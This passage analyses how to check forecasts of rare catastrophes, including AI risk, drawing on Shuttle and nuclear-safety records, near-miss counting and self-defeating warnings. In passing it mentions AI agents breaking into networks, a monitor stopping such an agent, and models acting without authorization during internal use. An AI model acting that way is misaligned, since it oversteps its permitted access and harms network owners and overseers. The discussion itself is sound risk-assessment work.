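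Anthropic came closer to a scorable estimate when it surveyed 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The three months have passed, so Anthropic could now report its best judgment of the answer. But the survey's lowest option, which METR criticized, covered every probability below 50%, so Anthropic could grade most employees only on whether they were on the right side of 50%.

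A developer could build a useful record within a year or two by forecasting events it can observe. Before each release, it could record the probability that outside testers will get past the model's safeguards within a month, that the model will exceed a given score on a fixed cybersecurity test, and that the model will act without authorization during internal use. The developer should have an outsider hold the forecasts and judge the outcomes, since its own staff can influence some of those outcomes. It could keep sensitive questions private and still publish the number of questions, the average scores, and the scores a simple baseline would have achieved.

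## Checking estimates of rare catastrophes

A developer can build a track record of forecasting events that happen several times a year, but nobody can build one for a rare catastrophe. Almost every year passes without such a catastrophe, and that is the likely outcome whether the estimated probability is low or high.

In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one. Such a year is therefore 0.997 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 1.012 times as probable under the lower estimate, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should give the lower one a 50.3% chance after one year without such an epidemic and a 53% chance after ten.

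The ratios for separate years multiply. To favor the lower estimate by ten to one, the number of quiet years, n, must satisfy

(0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ = 10, so n ≈ 190.

A single epidemic would favor the higher estimate by 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 to 1, and it would take about 133 years without an epidemic to offset that evidence.

A record of n years without a catastrophe also rules out very little by itself. The 95% upper bound on the yearly risk p is the value at which n such years in a row would have a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

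| Quiet years | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Three years without an AI catastrophe are not enough to reject an estimate that the yearly risk is 63%. Almost everyone still rejects that figure because of what they know about AI systems and attackers, so a critic should examine that knowledge.

These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. AI systems change quickly, so a year without a catastrophe in 2026 is even weaker evidence about the risk in 2030 than the table suggests.

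### The Space Shuttle

Waiting for outcomes is a far better check on an estimate when trials are frequent. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it near 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

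| Flights | Losses | Chance of at least that many losses at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 | 1 | 22% | 0.025% |
| Next 110 | 1 | 67% | 0.11% |
| All 135 | 2 | 39% | 0.00009%, or about one in a million |

The full record favors the engineers' figure over management's by about 260,000 to 1, and almost none of that evidence came from the safe flights. The 24 safe flights before Challenger favored management's figure by only 1.27 to 1. The loss of Challenger then favored the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1.

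The record refutes management's figure, but it doesn't show that the engineers were right, because NASA changed the Shuttle's design and procedures after the first loss. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's later risk model to estimate the risk at different stages of the program. The estimated risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell markedly only after the two accidents. Overall, it fell by almost a factor of ten. A similar NASA safety study, described in a press report reproduced on collectSPACE, put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Orr (2015), citing Hamlin's paper, gives a slightly lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight.

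If the figures of 1 in 9 and 1 in 10 are right, the engineers were also much too optimistic at first, and NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing those 24 flights safely. That many safe flights in a row would have been about 11 times as likely if the risk were the engineers' 1 in 100, so someone who judged by those flights alone would have favored the engineers' estimate over the higher figures. The overall record would then fit 1 in 100 because it averages a very dangerous early period with a safer later one.

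Before the Challenger accident, there was better evidence of the shuttle's risk than its record of safe flights. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that about 1 in 25 failed. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

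### Nuclear accidents and earlier risk studies

Nuclear power offers many more trials. Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that damages a reactor's core by listing the combinations of failures that could cause one and calculating the probability of each. Critics have compared these estimates with the observed number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The makers of three newer designs had claimed rates below one per million. Raju concluded that the record rules out such figures, even if safety has improved over time. But he compared the new designs' estimates with a record that comes mostly from older reactors. His model of improving safety also assumes that all reactors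 have the same accident rate at any given time and that they have become at most 50 times safer than the early ones. It therefore can't rule out that a new design is safer than the older reactors still running.

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counted five major core-damage accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Some guidelines require new plants to have a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which would mean an average of 0.15 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The limit for older plants is 1 in 10,000, which would mean 1.5. The record contradicts both figures less strongly if Fukushima counts as one accident instead of three, since a single tsunami caused all three.

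| Assumed risk per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of five or more | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.00006% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.9% | 19% |

The worldwide record is strong evidence against an average risk of 1 in 100,000 under either count. It would be fairly strong evidence against 1 in 10,000 only if the three Fukushima accidents had been independent, and they were not.

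Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) object to the whole comparison. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) argue that it treats all reactors as interchangeable, although reactors differ in design, location and regulation, and operators have modified many of them after accidents. Recent studies of American plants estimate an average core-damage risk of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The United States had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the estimated risk, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would be about 17%, so the American record doesn't contradict these studies.

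WASH-1400, the 1975 American study, had reached almost the same average. Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence, because the 1975 study didn't calculate the risk from earthquakes or from fires inside the plant. A total can therefore look right even when the study left out important causes.

The NRC's objection would apply even more strongly to AI. Reactors of one design run for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. Each year also gives forecasters only one observation of whether a global catastrophe occurs, so they need evidence from events that happen more often.

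### Near misses

A precursor is an event that did not cause an accident but would have if something else had also gone wrong. The NRC set up a program to study precursors in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). Its analysts calculate the probability that each event would have led to core damage (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*). Most reports turn out to be minor. Of the 165 event reports from plant operators in 2024, analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors (Hunter, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

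Wheatley and colleagues add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Imagine 1,000 reactor-years with 20 events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, four with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and one with a 1 in 50 chance. The estimated risk is

(0.002 + 0.004 + 0.02) ÷ 1,000 = 0.000026, or about 1 in 38,000 per reactor-year,

even though no accident happened. With this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the risk at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level close to what the risk studies give.

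Analysts can usually estimate the risk of a catastrophe from precursors only if the catastrophe would begin with the kind of event they are counting. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the method gives 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years without the events of the 2011 tsunami and 13.5 with them. The tsunami events account for about nine-tenths of the higher estimate, and the other precursors gave little sign of that danger.

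The probabilities attached to the precursors must also be right. The NRC calculates them with its own risk models, so a mistake in a model can affect both the original estimate and the check. About 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences of events that the NRC's models did not include.

AI has also had near misses, such as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, but nobody has a tested model for estimating how likely one of them was to become a catastrophe. If forecasters can't agree whether that chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, counting the incidents won't resolve their disagreement about the risk of catastrophe.

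Forecasters can still learn from near misses if they predict the number in advance. Suppose the forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 1.5% yearly risk expects six serious near misses next year, the one who gives 0.3% expects two, and five occur. If near misses happen independently, the likelihood ratio is (6 ÷ 2)⁵ × e⁻⁽⁶⁻²⁾ ≈ 4.5 in favor of the higher estimate, almost as high as the ratio of 5 that a catastrophe would provide. But the count is evidence about the risk of catastrophe only if the forecasters disagree about that risk because they expect different numbers of near misses. If both expected four and disagreed only about how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe, the count would favor neither estimate.

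Forecasters should also agree beforehand on how to interpret a near miss. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets, on one flight to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. The same disagreement can arise when a monitoring system stops an AI agent from breaking into a network. Even though the monitor worked, a forecaster who had counted on agents not trying to break in should raise her estimate.

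### Steps of a risk model

A forecaster who calculates her estimate from a chain of steps, as SaferAI does for cyberattacks, can check each step separately. For example, attackers try to enter networks every day, so she can check her estimate for that step without waiting for a catastrophe.

The nuclear industry's experience is encouraging. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates in operation generally agreed with the values in the risk studies. Experts had overestimated how often the events that start an accident would occur.

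Accurate estimates for each step produce an accurate total only if the model includes every important pathway. Analysts developed detailed models of fires only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and used them in industry-sponsored studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants. A French study later found that a reactor can pose as much risk at low power or when shut down as at full power. The NRC then commissioned similar studies of two American plants.

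The steps must also be independent, or the model must include the links between them. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail is about 1 in 100 billion. An accurate estimate of 10% for a single generator could therefore still have led to a figure for the whole plant that was far too low.

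An experiment that measures one step should change only the part of an estimate that depends on that step. For example, a forecaster's yearly risk of 0.3% might consist of 0.2% from novices who make a virus with AI's help and 0.1% from everything else. If an experiment shows that novices succeed only a fifth as often as she assumed, the novices' share falls to 0.04% and her total to 0.14%. The other 0.1% stays the same because the experiment did not test those pathways. This adjustment also assumes that the experiment resembles a real attack. The 2025 laboratory trial differed from one by supplying all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

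According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), how to combine test results, incident reports and experiments with human participants in one AI risk model is an open problem. The paper adds that data are especially sparse for improbable but very severe events.

### Accuracy on short-term questions

Another approach is to trust the catastrophe estimates of people who predict nearer events well. This works only if the same knowledge or habits make both kinds of forecast accurate. It also helps only if accurate forecasters agree with one another more than other people do, or at least give estimates that clearly differ from other people's.

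The laboratory trial allows a rough test because the same people both predicted its results and estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

| Before they knew the results | Median outbreak risk | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% |
| The 15 who predicted the trial best | 0.18% | 0.01% to 0.725% |

The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a slightly lower risk than the others, but the two groups' answers overlap almost entirely. The middle range of the 15 forecasters' answers runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 140, a more than 70-fold difference, so a minister who relied only on them would still not know how large a risk to prepare for.

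Accuracy may not explain even the small difference in the medians. The best group was the top 20%, a cut-off that Parry and colleagues call arbitrary. Ten of its 15 members were superforecasters, compared with 39% of the full panel, and none were virologists. Its median may therefore be lower because superforecasters tend to give lower estimates of catastrophe, regardless of how well they predict laboratory results. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was likewise almost unrelated to estimates of existential risk.

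Waiting won't show which estimate is right either. A year without a catastrophe favors an annual probability of 0.18% over one of 0.3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0012, so it would take about 1,900 such years to favor the lower estimate by ten to one.

A forecaster's short-term accuracy is more useful for checking her estimate of a catastrophe when the short-term questions are about steps in her own argument. If she expects a catastrophe because she thinks AI agents will soon break into power grids without human help, her record on forecasting such break-ins is more relevant than her record on forecasting AI companies' revenue, unless her argument depends on how fast those companies grow.

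### Warnings that prevent the event

A good warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that criminals will use a new model in a major attack this year, and a critic says 2%. The developer responds to the warning by adding safeguards that reduce the chance to 4%, and no attack happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.04, worse than the critic's 0.0004, although 20% may have been exactly right before the safeguards were added and the warning may have helped to prevent an attack.

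This can distort a long record too. Suppose she issues 50 such warnings, each correctly putting the risk at 20% if nobody acts. Developers act on 40 of them, cutting the risk to 2%, and ignore the other ten. The expected number of attacks is 40 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.20 = 2.8, or 5.6% of the cases, so she would appear to have overstated the risk more than threefold. Scoring only the ignored warnings would avoid this problem but might introduce another, because developers may ignore the warnings they have good reason to doubt.

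Risk studies of nuclear plants have the same problem, because operators repair the weaknesses the studies find. At the Beznau plant in Switzerland, the estimated risk fell sharply after the operator spent about half a billion dollars on protected safety systems. Never having an accident at Beznau wouldn't show that the earlier, higher estimate was wrong. For a fleet of 100 American reactors, the estimated yearly chance of core damage somewhere in the fleet also fell, from about 1% in the mid-1990s to about 0.5% in the 2010s. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to changes at the plants and partly to better models, so operators removed less danger than the fall suggests.

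A forecaster can fix this by publishing one estimate with the safeguards and another without them. In the example, she would publish 20% without the safeguards and 4% with them, and add that she thinks the developer is 70% likely to adopt them. Her overall estimate is then 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 20% = 8.8%. If the developer adopts the safeguards, an organizer should score the 4% estimate.

Similarly, when an operator proposes to change a plant, the NRC compares the estimated risk before and after the change, using the same model for both. Many of the model's errors affect both figures, so the difference between them is less sensitive to those errors than either figure alone.

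Estimates of the risk with and without extra safeguards must describe the same AI model and the same test results. Developers are more likely to add safeguards after alarming tests, so attacks could be more common among models with extra safeguards than among models without them. A forecaster who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that safeguards cause attacks.

When a forecaster publishes both figures, at most one can be scored, because only one of the conditions can come true for a given model. A forecaster who wants to frighten people can therefore exaggerate the 20% without hurting her record. Developers may also adopt only half of the safeguards, or switch them on months late, in which case neither figure applies. The forecaster can reduce this problem by listing the safeguards she means and the date by which they must be working. If the catastrophe is very rare, even the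 estimate that does apply is hard to check, because another year without one is almost no evidence.

Even if no attack has succeeded, the developer can partly check the higher figure by counting the attempts that its safeguards stop. If the forecaster assumed 50 serious attempts a year when she estimated 20%, and the logs contain three, she probably overstated the danger. But the logs leave out people who never tried because they knew about the safeguards, and attempts that the safeguards missed.
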